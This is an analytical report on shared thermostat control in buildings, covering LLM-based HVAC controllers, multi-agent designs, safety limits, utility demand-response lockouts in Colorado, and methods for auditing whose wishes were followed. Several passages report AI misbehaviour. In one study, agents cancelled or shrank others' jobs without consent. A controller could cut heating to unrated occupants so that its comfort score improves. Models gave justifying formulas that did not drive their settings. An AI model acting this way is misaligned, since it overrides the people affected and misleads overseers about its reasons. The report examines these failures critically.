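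### Wishes as text

A language model can receive all this information as text. In *ThermoLLM*, a simulated controller for five zones, the model gets a message every 15 minutes with the temperature, humidity and occupancy of each zone, the weather and the power in use. The message also describes how the zones connect to the equipment and what happened over the previous ten steps. The model replies with a heating and a cooling setpoint for each zone, and ordinary software checks these against fixed limits before applying them. The limits are wide, allowing a cooling setpoint as high as 30 °C. Occupants send no messages, and the controller accounts for their comfort only through the PMV.

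In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) gave a language model reports from people as well. In an early test with imaginary rooms, they told GPT-4 that someone in Room 1 rated their comfort at 5 out of 10. GPT-4 suggested that the person move to Room 3, which was warmer. A numerical controller could not have made that suggestion, which would be good advice for anyone free to choose a desk.

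A written request can also include a reason. "My fingers hurt below 23 °C" gives a controller more information than a vote for 25 °C. But a language model has no fixed p unless someone gives it one, so nobody can predict how many dollars it would spend to spare E that pain. It might also give more weight to a long, articulate message than to a short one from someone in greater discomfort.

Designers also decide which requests a text system is built to handle. Wang, Shen and Mehmani (2026), in *A Zero-Shot Multi-Agent Framework for Human-Building Interaction via Programmatic Reasoning*, tested a chat system that answers questions about commercial buildings but does not set temperatures. Two of the three researchers work for its vendor, Nantum AI. They wrote 24 test questions, 12 for managers, eight for building engineers and four for tenants. The managers' questions cover topics such as energy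 savings and emissions. The tenants' questions cover how warm the building is, how many people are in it, how it saves energy and why cutting carbon matters, but none is a complaint about being cold.

### Office-in-the-Loop

Sawada and colleagues then tested their system in a real office in Yokohama, Japan. Thirty people took part, and on an average day about 19 of them were in the room, which had seven heating and cooling units. The trial ran for six working weeks between 15 January and 8 March. (The seven and a half weeks that Neubauer and colleagues report include a two-week break.)

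Every two hours, GPT-4 received the temperature near each unit, the weather, an estimate of each unit's power use, and occupants' ratings from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). It was instructed to act as an HVAC manager and hold a target temperature while optimising energy use, and was given a range such as 18 to 26 °C. The software queried it ten times for settings and used the most common answer. People checked the settings and entered them on the thermostats. In a second version, another model also described a map showing the temperature across the office and where people were.

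The baseline was the office's usual winter setting, a constant 23 °C in automatic mode. The discomfort score in the table is the root mean square of the ratings, so a score of 0 would mean everyone who answered was comfortable.

| Method | Electricity per day | Saving | Discomfort score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 23 °C | 82.4 kWh | – | 1.180 | – |
| Language model | 42.9 kWh | 47.9% | 0.869 | 26.4% |
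| Language model with map | 53.6 kWh | 35.0% | 0.874 | 25.9% |

After adjusting for outdoor temperature and the number of people present, Sawada and colleagues estimated that the language model saved 49.5 kWh a day. The unadjusted difference was 39.5 kWh, so mild weather does not explain the savings.

A bigger problem is the baseline, which held one setpoint all day, while the language model could lower the setpoint or switch units off. On the afternoon of 7 March, the rooms were between 23 and 26 °C, with some units off and the rest set to 20 °C. An ordinary heating thermostat set to 20 °C would also have left the heaters off in those rooms. The trial shows that the office could use far less energy without making people less comfortable, but not that it needed a language model to do so. The published averages also imply that the baseline ran on only five or six days.

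The participants appear to have been colleagues of the two lead authors, who work at Mitsubishi Electric, a maker of air conditioners. They may have been more patient with the system than other office workers would be. The trial also covered only one room in one winter.

Of the three studies that Neubauer and colleagues rated as close to ready, two describe this programme and the third concerns organising building data. The evidence that language models are nearly ready to control buildings therefore comes from a single office. Before calling a comfort system nearly ready, the reviewers want evidence from at least one full heating or cooling season that people's preferences stay stable. They also conclude that instructions in a prompt cannot guarantee that a model respects temperature and equipment limits. They think the most credible next step is for a language model to propose setpoints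 that a physics-based model must approve. Speed is less of an obstacle, since one such system takes about two seconds per decision and room temperatures change over minutes or hours.

### Better scores in a worse building

The version without the map did not track where people were, so it could switch off the heating in an area where people were present but had not sent ratings. The discomfort score covered only areas with ratings, so those people could get colder without making the score worse, and the electricity saved would make the results look better.

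The version with the map kept the heating on near a window where people were working but had sent no ratings. It used about 11 kWh more per day than the version without the map, and the two discomfort scores were almost identical. Some of that extra electricity may have kept people warm who had sent no ratings, in which case the version with the map was better even though it saved less. But it relied on a commercial system that tracked people by Bluetooth. Neubauer and colleagues point out that European privacy law regulates data on occupants' presence, and that sending such data to a commercial model's servers may breach rules on where the data must be kept.

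The energy estimate given to GPT-4 was also unreliable. It assumed that a unit draws 3 kW when its setpoint is at least 1.5 °C above the room temperature, and nothing otherwise. A controller could bring the estimate to zero by keeping every setpoint less than 1.5 °C above the room temperature, even with the heaters running. Sawada and colleagues say the positive correlation between estimated and measured consumption supports using the estimate, but the correlation was only 0.21.

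Liang and colleagues' controller learns from overrides. It records +1 when someone turns the air conditioner on, −1 when someone turns it off, and 0 when nobody intervenes. Fewer overrides may mean that the controller has learned what people like, but overrides would also fall if an operator put the switch where people couldn't reach it.

In these examples, researchers wrote the instructions and chose the measurements. In an ordinary building, a vendor would probably write them and the operator might adjust them, while the occupants might never see them. A language model can also write the formula, as one did in OccuReward. Sawada and colleagues tried this with three models, asking each for the settings at one moment on 7 March and for a formula to justify them:

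- GPT-4o gave energy a weight of 0.6 and comfort 0.4.
- OpenAI's o1 gave comfort 1.0, energy 0.6 and sudden changes 0.3.
- Gemini 2.0 gave comfort 0.7 and energy 0.3.

All three models chose the same settings, with three units at 20 °C and four off. Sawada and colleagues take the formulas as evidence that such models can explain their choices rationally. But the models chose the same settings despite stating conflicting priorities, so the weights probably did not determine the settings. Gemini's formula does not lead to the settings it is supposed to justify. Its comfort term depends on the room's current temperature, not on the setpoint, and its energy term is smallest when the setpoint equals the room temperature. Taken literally, the formula would always set each unit to the room's current temperature. An owner who read "comfort 0.7" in such an explanation would learn very little about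 how the controller treats the occupants.

A language model may also fail to follow a formula it is given. In another early test, Sawada and colleagues gave GPT-4 a reward function from earlier research and a cooling target of 22 °C. It cooled a room at 19 °C more than a room at 23 °C, and it ranked the rooms consistently in only about 30% of trials. Newer models are much better at arithmetic, but ordinary optimisation software can minimise a formula exactly with very little computation. A language model is more useful for turning people's messages into the numbers that such software uses.

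### One agent for everyone or one each

A building could use one language-model agent for all its occupants or a separate one for each. Two studies of this choice compare different things, although they seem to disagree.

Lee, Choi and Mutlu (2025), in *MAP*, divided the work of serving several people among three agents, each of which serves everyone. One plans, one breaks the planner's questions into smaller ones, and one looks up the answers in people's stored preferences. Lee and colleagues compared this team with a single GPT-4 agent in three scenarios, including housemates sharing a thermostat. Each scenario had 60 rules about three people's schedules and preferences, which produced 12 conflicts. The team did much better than the single agent in all three scenarios. The single agent found only about half of the rules in some tests and resolved as few as 30% of the conflicts.

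Much of the single agent's trouble came from overlooking rules, which newer models would probably do less often. A conflict counted as resolved when the agent's answer matched that of the researcher who designed the scenario. In a care home, for example, the designer's rule was to serve residents in alphabetical order. The test therefore measured how well the agents applied a priority rule, not whether the rule was fair. Based on the results of a trial with twelve people, Lee and colleagues stressed that users should be able to check the system's resolutions.

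*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of agents that each serve one person with a single coordinator that serves everyone, using up to five recent models in four simulated settings. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, a team whose agents could message each other achieved 30%, and a team that could not communicate achieved 7%.

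Larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25% when the number of agents rose from four to sixteen. Some models' agents also cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent, on average between four and seven times per trial. The group usually scored higher in those trials than in trials of the same scenario without interference.

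The setting closest to a shared thermostat was a group food order or booking, because one final choice bound everyone, though none of the settings was a building. In each case, one person made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. The message almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases it arrived too late for that agent to consider it. Agents sharing a thermostat could fail in the same way if one changed the setpoint before reading the others' messages.

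Simple rules closed much of the gap. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed group orders with a check that blocked the final step until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of reruns with the check honoured the request, compared with 46% without it. In a simulated clinic, three clear instructions about urgent patients raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator without those instructions. Clear procedures therefore mattered at least as much as the number of agents. Language models made the judgements about consent, and the researchers did not check them against human judgements.

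A building could use both arrangements. Each occupant's agent would know that person's needs and report a temperature, and a single controller would wait for all the reports before applying a published rule. If the rule were the median, the agents would have nothing to negotiate, and E's agent would gain nothing for E by reporting a temperature other than 25 °C. The agents would also not have to reveal why their users wanted a given temperature. A single shared agent would need information about A's heart and E's arthritis, and it would weigh these conditions according to instructions that neither A nor E wrote.

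## Safety limits and emergency control by utilities

Some settings are so dangerous that a controller should never choose them, however the occupants vote and whatever money those settings would save. A safety limit removes them before the controller compares the others. Giving safety a very heavy weight in the comparison doesn't guarantee this, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

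Suppose the controller's formula for an office tower includes a penalty of $500 a day for each degree below 16 °C. If letting the tower cool to 15 °C over a freezing holiday would save $700 a day, the controller will do it, and the guards and cleaners will be cold. If 16 °C were a fixed limit instead, the controller would not choose 15 °C at any energy price.

Limits cause trouble when they conflict. During a wildfire, the outdoor air that a building needs to dilute carbon dioxide also brings in smoke, and there may be no setting that meets both the limit on smoke and the minimum for fresh air. A controller that weights these goals could still rank the options, but one that uses limits would have no permitted setting. Its designer therefore has to decide in advance which limit to relax first, or when to hand control to a person.

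### Limits on air and temperature

Fresh air needs a firm minimum because heating or cooling it costs money and people may not notice when they get too little. ASHRAE's ventilation standard, 62.1, requires an office to supply at least 2.5 litres of outdoor air per second for each person, plus 0.3 for each square metre of floor. If the five-person floor covers 100 square metres, it needs 12.5 + 30 = 42.5 litres per second. A controller that only minimised cost would close the damper until the floor got less than that on very hot or cold days.

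Legal temperature limits vary by country and type of building. Spain's Royal Decree 486/1997 requires 17 to 27 °C in workplaces where people do sedentary work. The app on the five-person floor accepts temperatures up to 28 °C, so in Spain the controller would have to cap the result at 27 °C. New York City requires landlords to heat homes to at least 68 °F (20 °C) on days between October and May when it is below 55 °F (13 °C) outside. At night the minimum is 62 °F (17 °C).

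Hospitals need tighter limits. ASHRAE's Standard 170 specifies 20 to 24 °C for an operating room, 20 air changes an hour, and higher air pressure than in the corridor, so that air flows out of the room. A surgeon in a heavy gown may want the room cooler, but the airflow and pressure protect an unconscious patient, who cannot vote on the settings, from infection.

General limits do not protect everyone. An office at 17 °C would be legal in Spain but might be dangerous for A's heart. The occupational health adviser sends the controller a private weight for E's arthritis and could also send it a private minimum temperature for A.

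### Does safety always come first?

The rule that safety always comes first, taken literally, would justify any amount of discomfort for the slightest reduction in risk. Suppose a fault in the floor's cooling fan has a 1 in 10 million chance each day of starting a fire that kills someone. That is slightly less than the risk of dying on a ten-mile drive in the United States. Switching off the fan would remove the risk, but the floor would reach 30 °C and stay there until a technician came.

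The total distance from people's preferred temperatures would then rise from 8 to 38 person-degrees. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so avoiding the daily risk is worth about $1.30. Even at 50 cents per person-degree, avoiding the extra discomfort is worth $15 a day. The five occupants could reasonably choose to keep the fan running, but a controller that always put safety first would switch it off.

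A limit avoids this mistake if it forbids only risks above a set level, such as a daily fire risk of 1 in 100,000, and lets the controller weigh smaller risks against comfort and cost. Whoever sets the level still has to compare risk with comfort, but they do so once, in advance, and the controller cannot change the level later to save money.

A safety limit works only if its sensor is accurate. If a draught chills a sensor to 15 °C while the room is at 24 °C, an AI that strictly enforces a minimum temperature will heat the warm room even if everyone complains. Most alarms may also be false, because real dangers are rare. If a building has a gas leak once in 1,000 years and a false alarm every two years, only about 1 alarm in 500 is real.

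It may still be right to open the dampers at every alarm, because doing so does little harm and a real leak could kill people. But shutting off a hospital's boilers in January could hurt patients, so a designer might install three sensors there and have the system shut off the boilers only when at least two detect a leak.

### Safety commands in a smart home

*S5-SHB Agent* (Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart home in which safety commands override all others. Ten software agents run the home. Seven are language models responsible for safety, health, security, privacy, energy, climate and maintenance. The other three detect anomalies, interpret residents' requests and settle conflicts. The seven language models receive the same sensor readings every 20 seconds and propose commands.

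When agents send different commands to the same device, the system goes through up to four stages:

1. If one of the commands comes from the safety agent, it wins.
2. Otherwise, a language model picks the winner, using the sensor readings, the residents' preferences and the agents' priorities.
3. If the language model fails, the system scores each agent with a formula and the highest score wins.
4. As a last resort, the agent with the highest priority wins.

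The formula in the third stage is:

score = 0.6 × acceptance rate × (1 − 0.5 × conflict rate) + 0.4 × priority

The acceptance rate is the share of an agent's past commands that the system accepted, and the conflict rate is the share that clashed with other agents' commands. The energy agent has a priority of 0.6 and the climate agent, which controls temperature, has 0.5. Suppose the system has accepted all their past commands, and that 20% of the energy agent's commands and 40% of the climate agent's clashed with others. Their scores are then 0.78 and 0.68, so the energy agent wins. The formula lowers an agent's score for past conflicts even if the agent was right each time.

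Residents can use a slider to favour comfort over energy. Energy has the higher priority at the neutral position. The two priorities change linearly as the slider moves, and climate overtakes energy only in the last quarter of its range. A resident who moves the slider slightly towards comfort might reasonably expect comfort to take priority, but in the last stage energy still would.

Residents can change 18 of the system's 27 settings. The other nine, which include the safety thresholds, are locked for everyone. This prevents someone from disabling a gas alarm because it is annoying. But if a threshold is wrong, nobody in the home can correct it.

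The quickest safety responses use no AI. Simple rules in the devices respond, for example, when carbon monoxide reaches 50 parts per million, or when the temperature rises above 30 °C or falls below 16 °C. These rules act before any language model processes the readings, and they keep working if all the language models are offline. They would also act on a faulty reading before anything could check it.

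The safety agent's authority is harder to justify than these fixed rules, because its commands override all others simply for coming from that agent, whether or not the danger is serious. If its language model wrongly classified 24 °C as dangerous to someone, the resulting command would take priority even if the model had low confidence. A fixed limit can also be wrong, but its errors are predictable, and an engineer can find them before anyone moves in.

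Rangila and colleagues tested the system only in simulation. In ten sessions, it accepted all 3,916 of the agents' decisions, but this seems to mean only that they passed the system's own checks, not that they were right. In other sessions, which included emergencies such as smoke and a gas leak, the safety agent's decisions rose from 27 to 50. The researchers report no test with a faulty sensor. The home has only one climate agent, so the four stages settle conflicts between energy and comfort but not between two residents who want different temperatures.

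### How demand response works

An emergency can also begin outside the building. Electricity supply and demand have to match at all times. In *Electricity Demand Response*, O'Connor (2026) explained to Colorado's legislators that demand exceeding supply can damage equipment and cause long blackouts. To prevent that, a utility may cut power to one area after another for short periods, which engineers call rolling blackouts.

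Demand response gives the utility a milder option and can save it the cost of running its most expensive power stations. O'Connor cites a 2025 assessment that these programmes could meet about 6.5% of peak demand in organised wholesale electricity markets.

The utility Xcel Energy runs AC Rewards, a typical thermostat programme, for homes in Colorado and several other states. Xcel's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes the results of the consultancy Guidehouse's evaluation of the 2020 season in Colorado. A customer with central air conditioning enrols by registering an internet-connected thermostat online and receives a $100 bill credit. Xcel can then adjust the thermostat on hot weekdays, during periods it calls events.

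For two hours before an event, Xcel lowers most thermostats by 2 °F (1.1 °C) to cool homes in advance. During the event, it raises the setpoint by 4 °F (2.2 °C) for four or six hours, and the air conditioner stays off until the home warms to the new setpoint. In an ordinary event, customers can override the change by adjusting the thermostat by hand. Xcel called 15 events in the summer of 2020. It pays customers another $25 each year for staying enrolled.

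If the five-person floor were at 22 °C and followed this pattern, pre-cooling would take it to 20.9 °C, which is 4.1 °C below E's favourite temperature. The event would then take it to 24.2 °C, which would be worse than usual for A, B and C but better for D and E. E would be most uncomfortable during pre-cooling, before the event began. Most newly enrolled customers in Guidehouse's survey did not know that the programme included pre-cooling.

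### The Colorado lockouts

On 30 August 2022, Xcel removed the option to override and locked 22,000 Colorado customers out of their thermostats for hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Temperatures had risen above 90 °F (32 °C), air conditioner use was heavy, and a power plant in Pueblo had failed unexpectedly. KNSI (2022) put total enrolment in all states at about 45,600, so the lockout affected nearly half of the programme's customers.

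Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home in Arvada and found that Xcel had locked the thermostat at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C). Their air conditioners may have been unable to keep up, or Xcel may have locked their thermostats at a higher temperature than the one Talarico saw.

Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, told Denver7 that for the first time in the programme's six years, customers could not override an event. The rules apparently allowed this, since Boston 25 News (2022) reported that customers could opt out at any time except in rare system emergencies.

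A similar case followed in August 2026. Kyri Baker told the Denver station KUSA that she could not set her thermostat below 79 °F, according to KPRC AM 950's *Woman Blocked From Lowering Temperature By Thermostat Due To Grid Stress* (2026). She wanted 75 °F (24 °C) so that her daughter could fall asleep. KPRC AM 950 connects the case to Saver's Switch, an Xcel programme that cycles air conditioners off and on. KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) instead names AC Rewards, which is more likely because it works by changing the thermostat's setting.

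On the current enrolment page for AC Rewards, Xcel Energy still offers Colorado customers $100 for joining and $25 a year. It also promises that they can "opt out of any event, any time", and mentions no exception for emergencies. Colorado Springs Utilities, a neighbouring utility, is more open about emergencies. On its enrolment form, it asks whether the customer will allow small adjustments on days of high demand "or in the event of a system emergency", but it does not mention customers losing the ability to override.

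### The utility's argument

Xcel makes four claims in defence of the lockouts: customers consented, they had fair notice, Xcel paid them, and the alternative might have been blackouts. If all four are true, the utility seems entitled to lock the thermostats.

Romine most stressed the premise that customers consent. "It's a voluntary program," he told Denver7, adding that customers agree to give up some control. But customers who enrol after reading that they can opt out at any time have not clearly agreed to a lock, even if the full terms permit one. In Denver7's follow-up report, Thomas Nunley said he had never joined the programme or received any payment, but Xcel had locked his thermostat anyway. Xcel replied in general terms that customers sign up voluntarily.

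Even clear consent from one person does not cover everyone in the home. The households in Guidehouse's survey averaged about three people in summer. If the 22,000 locked homes were similar, about 66,000 people lived in them, and perhaps two-thirds had never personally enrolled. Many had no doubt discussed it with the person who did. Talarico may have been one of the residents who had not enrolled, since Denver7 described the house as his partner's, though he called it "our house".

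Guests and small children have not agreed to let the utility control the temperature, and they are not paid for it. Xcel could reply that people in a home routinely live with the account holder's choices and that a guest can leave. That is a good reply when the home is a few degrees warmer than usual, but not when a baby is in a bedroom at 88 °F.

If Xcel thinks it needs consent before locking the thermostats of neighbours who never enrolled, it needs some justification other than preventing a blackout for locking out the guest without consent. A blackout would harm the neighbours as well as the guest, so preventing one would justify both locks equally.

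The gap in consent is wider in shared offices. AC Rewards is for homes, and Xcel Energy's *Program FAQs* for Minnesota exclude flats, condominiums and mobile homes. An office would need a programme for businesses, and the owner or the tenant firm would enrol on behalf of everyone inside. None of the five occupants would have consented, and the night cleaner might never learn the programme existed.

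Xcel's own evaluation weakens the premise about notice. In surveys after events in 2020, only 44% of customers knew that one had taken place. Among customers who noticed events that summer, 21% said they had heard in advance through the thermostat's app, which was the only form of advance notice. Xcel's website had offered notice by email, but the company sent none.

In April 2022, four months before the lockout, Xcel Energy announced that it would improve its communications about events that year. Lisa Bledsoe of Greeley, who was not in AC Rewards but had joined Saver's Switch a decade earlier, thought her air conditioner had broken and paid $99 for a service call. When Denver7 asked about better notice, Romine called it "a terrific point". Although Xcel could not have known a day ahead that a power plant would fail, it could have told every customer at enrolment that a lockout was possible.

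Payment makes the arrangement fairer for account holders, although the amount is small. A $25 credit spread over 15 events is $1.67 per event. For a household of three whose rooms warmed by the full 2.2 °C, that is about 25 cents per person for each degree of warming during an event of four to six hours. Most customers seem to find this acceptable. About 90% said they were likely to stay in the programme, and only about 4% a year left, but those figures predate the lockout. The credit also goes to whoever pays the bill, who may not be the person who is hot.

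Whether preventing blackouts justifies the lock depends on how much the lock reduced demand. If each of the 22,000 homes used 1 kilowatt less, they would have cut demand by 22 megawatts in total, but most of them would have taken part without a lock. If 20% would have overridden the event, the lock accounted for 4.4 megawatts of that cut.

Xcel would have had to cut off about 1,500 homes at a time to save the same amount of power with rolling blackouts, assuming 3 kW per home. Keeping 4,400 unwilling households at 79 °F for an afternoon might well be better, since a blackout also stops lifts and medical equipment. But that is true only if Xcel was within a few megawatts of needing blackouts. Romine did not say in either interview with Denver7 how close it had come.

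The lock also puts the whole burden on people who volunteered to help. A neighbour who never enrolled could cool an empty house to 70 °F (21 °C) throughout the emergency. Baker made a similar complaint in 2026, saying she was doing her part for the grid and being penalised for it. Xcel does ask other customers to save power, for example by text on days above 90 °F (Denver7, *Xcel Energy asks customers in Colorado to cut back power use*), but they are free to ignore the messages.

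### Newer programmes

Some newer programmes make smaller changes. In Illinois, a programme for the Chicago area will raise thermostats by a degree or two during heatwaves in homes that choose to take part. Inside Climate News' *Smart Thermostats Will Soon Come to the Rescue During Heatwaves* describes the change as barely noticeable in each home, but the combined effect across the region as equivalent to several power plants. If many homes make small changes, the utility has less reason to require large ones from any single home.

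Joining has also become easier, which may weaken consent. Some thermostat makers ask customers during installation whether they would take part in programmes that help the grid. According to Advanced Energy United's *How Illinois is Unlocking Access to Significant VPP Capacity*, the makers can then enrol everyone who said yes in the programme run by ComEd, the Chicago utility, without asking again. Someone who taps "yes" during installation may not know how hot the house could get or whether they can override the utility's changes.

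Renew Home, one of the companies that plan to use ComEd's programme, became Everyday Electric in October 2026 (Martucci, 2026, *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches ‘whole-home’ virtual power plant*). A virtual power plant is a network of small devices that together relieve the grid as a power station would. Canary Media's *As utility costs rise, can ‘background’ smart thermostats offer relief?* describes how Renew Home's thermostats also shifted energy use in the background, without any utility managing them. The company says they cut demand at one utility by 50 megawatts during a winter storm in January 2026.

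These background changes can leave people unsure who is controlling their home. In Guidehouse's focus groups, some AC Rewards customers could not tell Xcel's events from the energy-saving adjustments that their thermostats made anyway. Another utility found that customers with both kinds of adjustment left its programme at a higher rate.

Batteries can relieve the grid without making anyone hot. *Illinois regulators approve ComEd VPP under new clean energy law* (Martucci, 2026) reports the approval of a ComEd programme that will draw on small batteries during heatwaves. *The Clean and Reliable Grid Affordability Act* (Sherman, 2026) explains that ComEd expects the programme to start in spring 2027. The state's planned rebate is $300 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, or $3,000 for a 10 kWh battery. The $3,000 is 30 times what Xcel pays a customer for enrolling a thermostat, so thermostats will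 probably remain the cheaper option for some time.

### How often people override

Guidehouse's surveys for Xcel Energy give some evidence of how people behave when they can override. After three events in 2020, 44% of the customers who knew about the event said they had opted out. The figure was 20% when customers who had not noticed the event were included. Most people who opted out had noticed the temperature change rather than a notification.

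The customers who noticed events may have been the ones whose homes became hottest, so telling the others would not necessarily make 44% of them opt out too. These figures therefore don't show that it is better for an operator not to tell people about events. The figures are also self-reported, and people are sometimes wrong about whether an event happened. When Guidehouse surveyed 83 customers on a day without an event, 13 said one had taken place.

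### A lock, a free override or a lost reward

A lock gives the utility the most predictable saving, which helps when a power plant has just failed. It is also the most dangerous option for the people inside, because the utility doesn't know who is ill. Limiting the size of the adjustment does not remove this danger. According to its *TempWise Pilot Program FAQ*, for example, Seattle City Light limits each adjustment to 3 °F (1.7 °C) and three hours but sets no maximum temperature, so a home already at 82 °F could go to 85 °F (29 °C). Guidehouse advised Xcel to consider a temperature threshold. A lock that released automatically at a set indoor temperature would put a safety limit on the utility as well as the occupants.

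A free override protects people better, and the utility can make up for the lost savings by enrolling more homes. If 20% of customers override, 27,500 enrolled homes save as much power as 22,000 locked ones. At $125 each for the first year, the extra 5,500 homes would cost Xcel about $690,000. If 44% overrode, perhaps on an exceptionally hot day, the utility would need about 39,000 homes. It would also have to estimate in advance how many customers would override, and guessing too low could cause a blackout.

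One compromise is to let customers override the utility but lose some or all of their reward. Alarm.com's *Manage Thermostat Rewards Program* allows customers to opt out of any event but warns that this may reduce their incentives. A customer who lost the whole $25 at the first override of the summer would have no financial reason to take part in the remaining events, whereas losing $1.67 for each override would keep the incentive the same all summer. Like VCG payments, either penalty would fall hardest on poor and sick people, so overrides for medical reasons should be free.

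In a shared building, an override by one person changes the temperature for everyone. During an event at 24.2 °C, the room would be 4.2 °C above A's ideal temperature, so A might cancel every event, although D and E prefer the warmer room. A majority vote would also cancel the events, because C also prefers 22 °C. If the utility paid the owner, the occupants would lose nothing by cancelling, and the owner would have a reason to make the override hard to find. Sharing the payment among the occupants would let them decide whether it was enough to justify the extra heat. Whatever they decided, any occupant should be able to stop an event for health reasons without telling colleagues why.

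## How to audit whose wishes the system followed

An owner who hid the override button could still tell the occupants that they controlled the temperature. To test such a claim, an auditor must check whether the system followed its stated rule, whether the rule was fair, and whether the people who set it had the authority to set it. A system can pass one test and fail the others. For example, if the owner takes an extra ballot and announces it on the notice by the door, the software may follow its stated rule exactly, but the rule may still be unfair to D and E, and the lease may require the tenant's agreement to any change.

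The three questions need different evidence. An auditor can check whether the software followed the rule by repeating its calculations. Judging fairness means choosing a standard and comparing people's discomfort over weeks or months. Authority depends on documents outside the software, such as the lease, employment contracts and the minutes of any consultation.

### One day's record

On a winter weekday, the published rule for the five-person floor takes the median of the occupants' requests and two fixed ballots, which the owner has placed at 20 °C to save energy. If the number of ballots is even, the software takes the lower of the two middle figures. The record for that day might contain these entries:

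| Entry | 9 a.m. | 2 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | A 20, B 21, C 22, D 24, E 25 °C | Same |
| People present | Five | Five |
| Rule in force | Median, lower middle figure | Same |
| Weights in force | One ballot per occupant, two for the owner | Same |
| Limits applied | 18–26 °C, no effect on the result | Same |
| Setting chosen | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Override | None | 23 °C for two hours, by the duty engineer, after E phoned |

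In order, the seven ballots are 20, 20, 20, 21, 22, 24 and 25 °C. The middle one is 21 °C, so the setting of 20 °C is wrong. An auditor can establish this from a single entry, without statistics.

Without the override entry, someone who looked only at the afternoon's temperature might conclude that the rule favoured D and E, when E got a warmer room by knowing whom to phone. The record should also include the measured temperature, because a stuck damper can keep a room from reaching the correct setpoint.

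The software could have produced the 20 °C by leaving out E's request, or someone could have caused it by giving the owner a third ballot. The auditor can tell these faults apart by running a copy of the controller with invented requests, in which one person asks for 22 °C and everyone else asks for 24 °C. The published rule always gives 24 °C for these requests.

| What the software did | The real morning | E at 22 °C, others at 24 °C | B at 22 °C, others at 24 °C |
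|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the rule | 21 °C | 24 °C | 24 °C |
| Left out E | 20 °C | 24 °C | 22 °C |
| Gave the owner a third ballot | 20 °C | 22 °C | 22 °C |

These tests assume that the record is accurate. If the software lost E's request before saving it, the record would contain four requests, for which 20 °C is the correct result, and the auditor might think E hadn't voted. E could prove otherwise with a receipt from the app showing the time and the figure entered. Similarly, if the record listed three ballots for the owner, the calculation would match, and the auditor would discover the change only by comparing the record with a dated copy of the notice. The auditor therefore needs some evidence kept where the operator cannot alter it.

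### Replaying decisions without one person

An auditor can also measure a person's influence by rerunning a decision without that person's vote. If the controller works correctly on the winter morning, removing E's vote while keeping the owner's two ballots lowers the setting from 21 to 20 °C, so E's vote raised it by one degree.

In summer, when the owner's ballots are at 26 °C and the software takes the higher middle figure, the setting is 24 °C with or without E's vote. But E could still have changed the result, because the setting would have fallen to 22 °C if E had entered 22 °C. The auditor should therefore try different figures for E as well as removing E's vote. If no figure from E ever changes the setting, whatever the others request, E has no influence.

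Replays are harder with more complicated controllers. A different setting at nine changes how warm people feel at eleven, and so how they vote. The auditor can avoid this problem by replaying each decision separately under the recorded conditions, but then misses effects that build up over the day. A learning controller may also have learned from E's past votes, and removing today's vote doesn't remove that influence. To measure that influence, the auditor would have to retrain the controller without any of E's data.

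A language model can give different answers to the same input, so an auditor would have to run both versions of the input many times and compare how often each setting came up. The operator would also need to have saved the exact instructions and model version, and the vendor might have withdrawn that model by the time of the audit.

### Comparing groups, savings and explanations

Even if the software follows its rule, one group may regularly be less comfortable than another. At 21 °C, D is 3 degrees and E is 4 degrees from their preferred temperatures, while nobody else is more than 1 degree away. If D and E are the only women on the floor, the rule appears to disadvantage women, but there would be a 1 in 10 chance of the two women being the least comfortable even if sex had no effect. Since no result could be more extreme, a test on this floor cannot reach the usual significance threshold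 of 1 in 20.

A longer record adds little, because it covers the same five people with much the same preferences. Pooling many floors would give a better test, but the average could look good even if one floor did badly, and the operator would have to collect data on people's sex, age or health. Zaregarizi and Yavari recommend adding their inequality index to the dashboards that building staff already use. This would help staff notice a growing gap, but if the dashboard calculated satisfaction from group profiles instead of votes, it would show how a typical woman of E's age is expected to feel, even if E had reported something different.

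Claims about savings need a baseline, an estimate of what the building would have used without the new system. Suppose a floor used 100 kWh a day last January and 80 this January, which was milder. If, judging by past records, the old controls would probably have used 85 kWh in this January's weather, the saving is only about 6%, not the 20% the owner might claim. A stronger test switches between the old and new controls in randomly chosen weeks, although occupants then have to live with the worse system for half the trial. The old controls should also be sensibly adjusted before the test. The auditor should report discomfort beside the savings, because wrongly setting the five-person floor to 20 °C instead of 21 °C saves energy but adds 3 person-degrees of discomfort.

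To test an explanation, the auditor changes the supposed cause and checks whether the setting changes. Suppose the controller correctly chooses 21 °C and the app displays "This is the middle of what people asked for." Without the owner's ballots, the setting would be 22 °C, so the message leaves out one of the causes. A language model's explanations especially need this test, because the stated reason may have played no part in the decision, as with the formulas Sawada and colleagues collected.

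### TREATI's record of reasons

Some systems store the reasons for a decision when they make it. TREATI, a design for shared offices, records each dispute as an issue, a proposed decision, the alternatives, and the arguments about them, including their goals and shortcomings. It adapts a method that Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel published in 1970 for recording how groups argue about difficult problems.

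*Towards Resolving Thermal Comfort Conflicts in Shared Spaces* (von Frankenberg, 2021) illustrates the process with an example. Eleven people share an office at 21 °C on a hot day. Most want it warmer, but Sami and the boss, who is wearing a suit, want it cooler. TREATI collects the votes, looks for causes, and finds a draught from an open door and sun on the boss's back. It then compares several solutions and proposes raising the temperature to 23 °C, closing the door and the boss's shades, and turning on Sami's desk fan. The facility manager reviews the proposal and applies it.

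The example also contains an error that an audit should catch by comparing the votes sent with the votes counted. The narrator and six colleagues ask for more warmth, which makes seven votes, but TREATI's list contains only six. The error doesn't change the decision and is presumably a slip in the writing.

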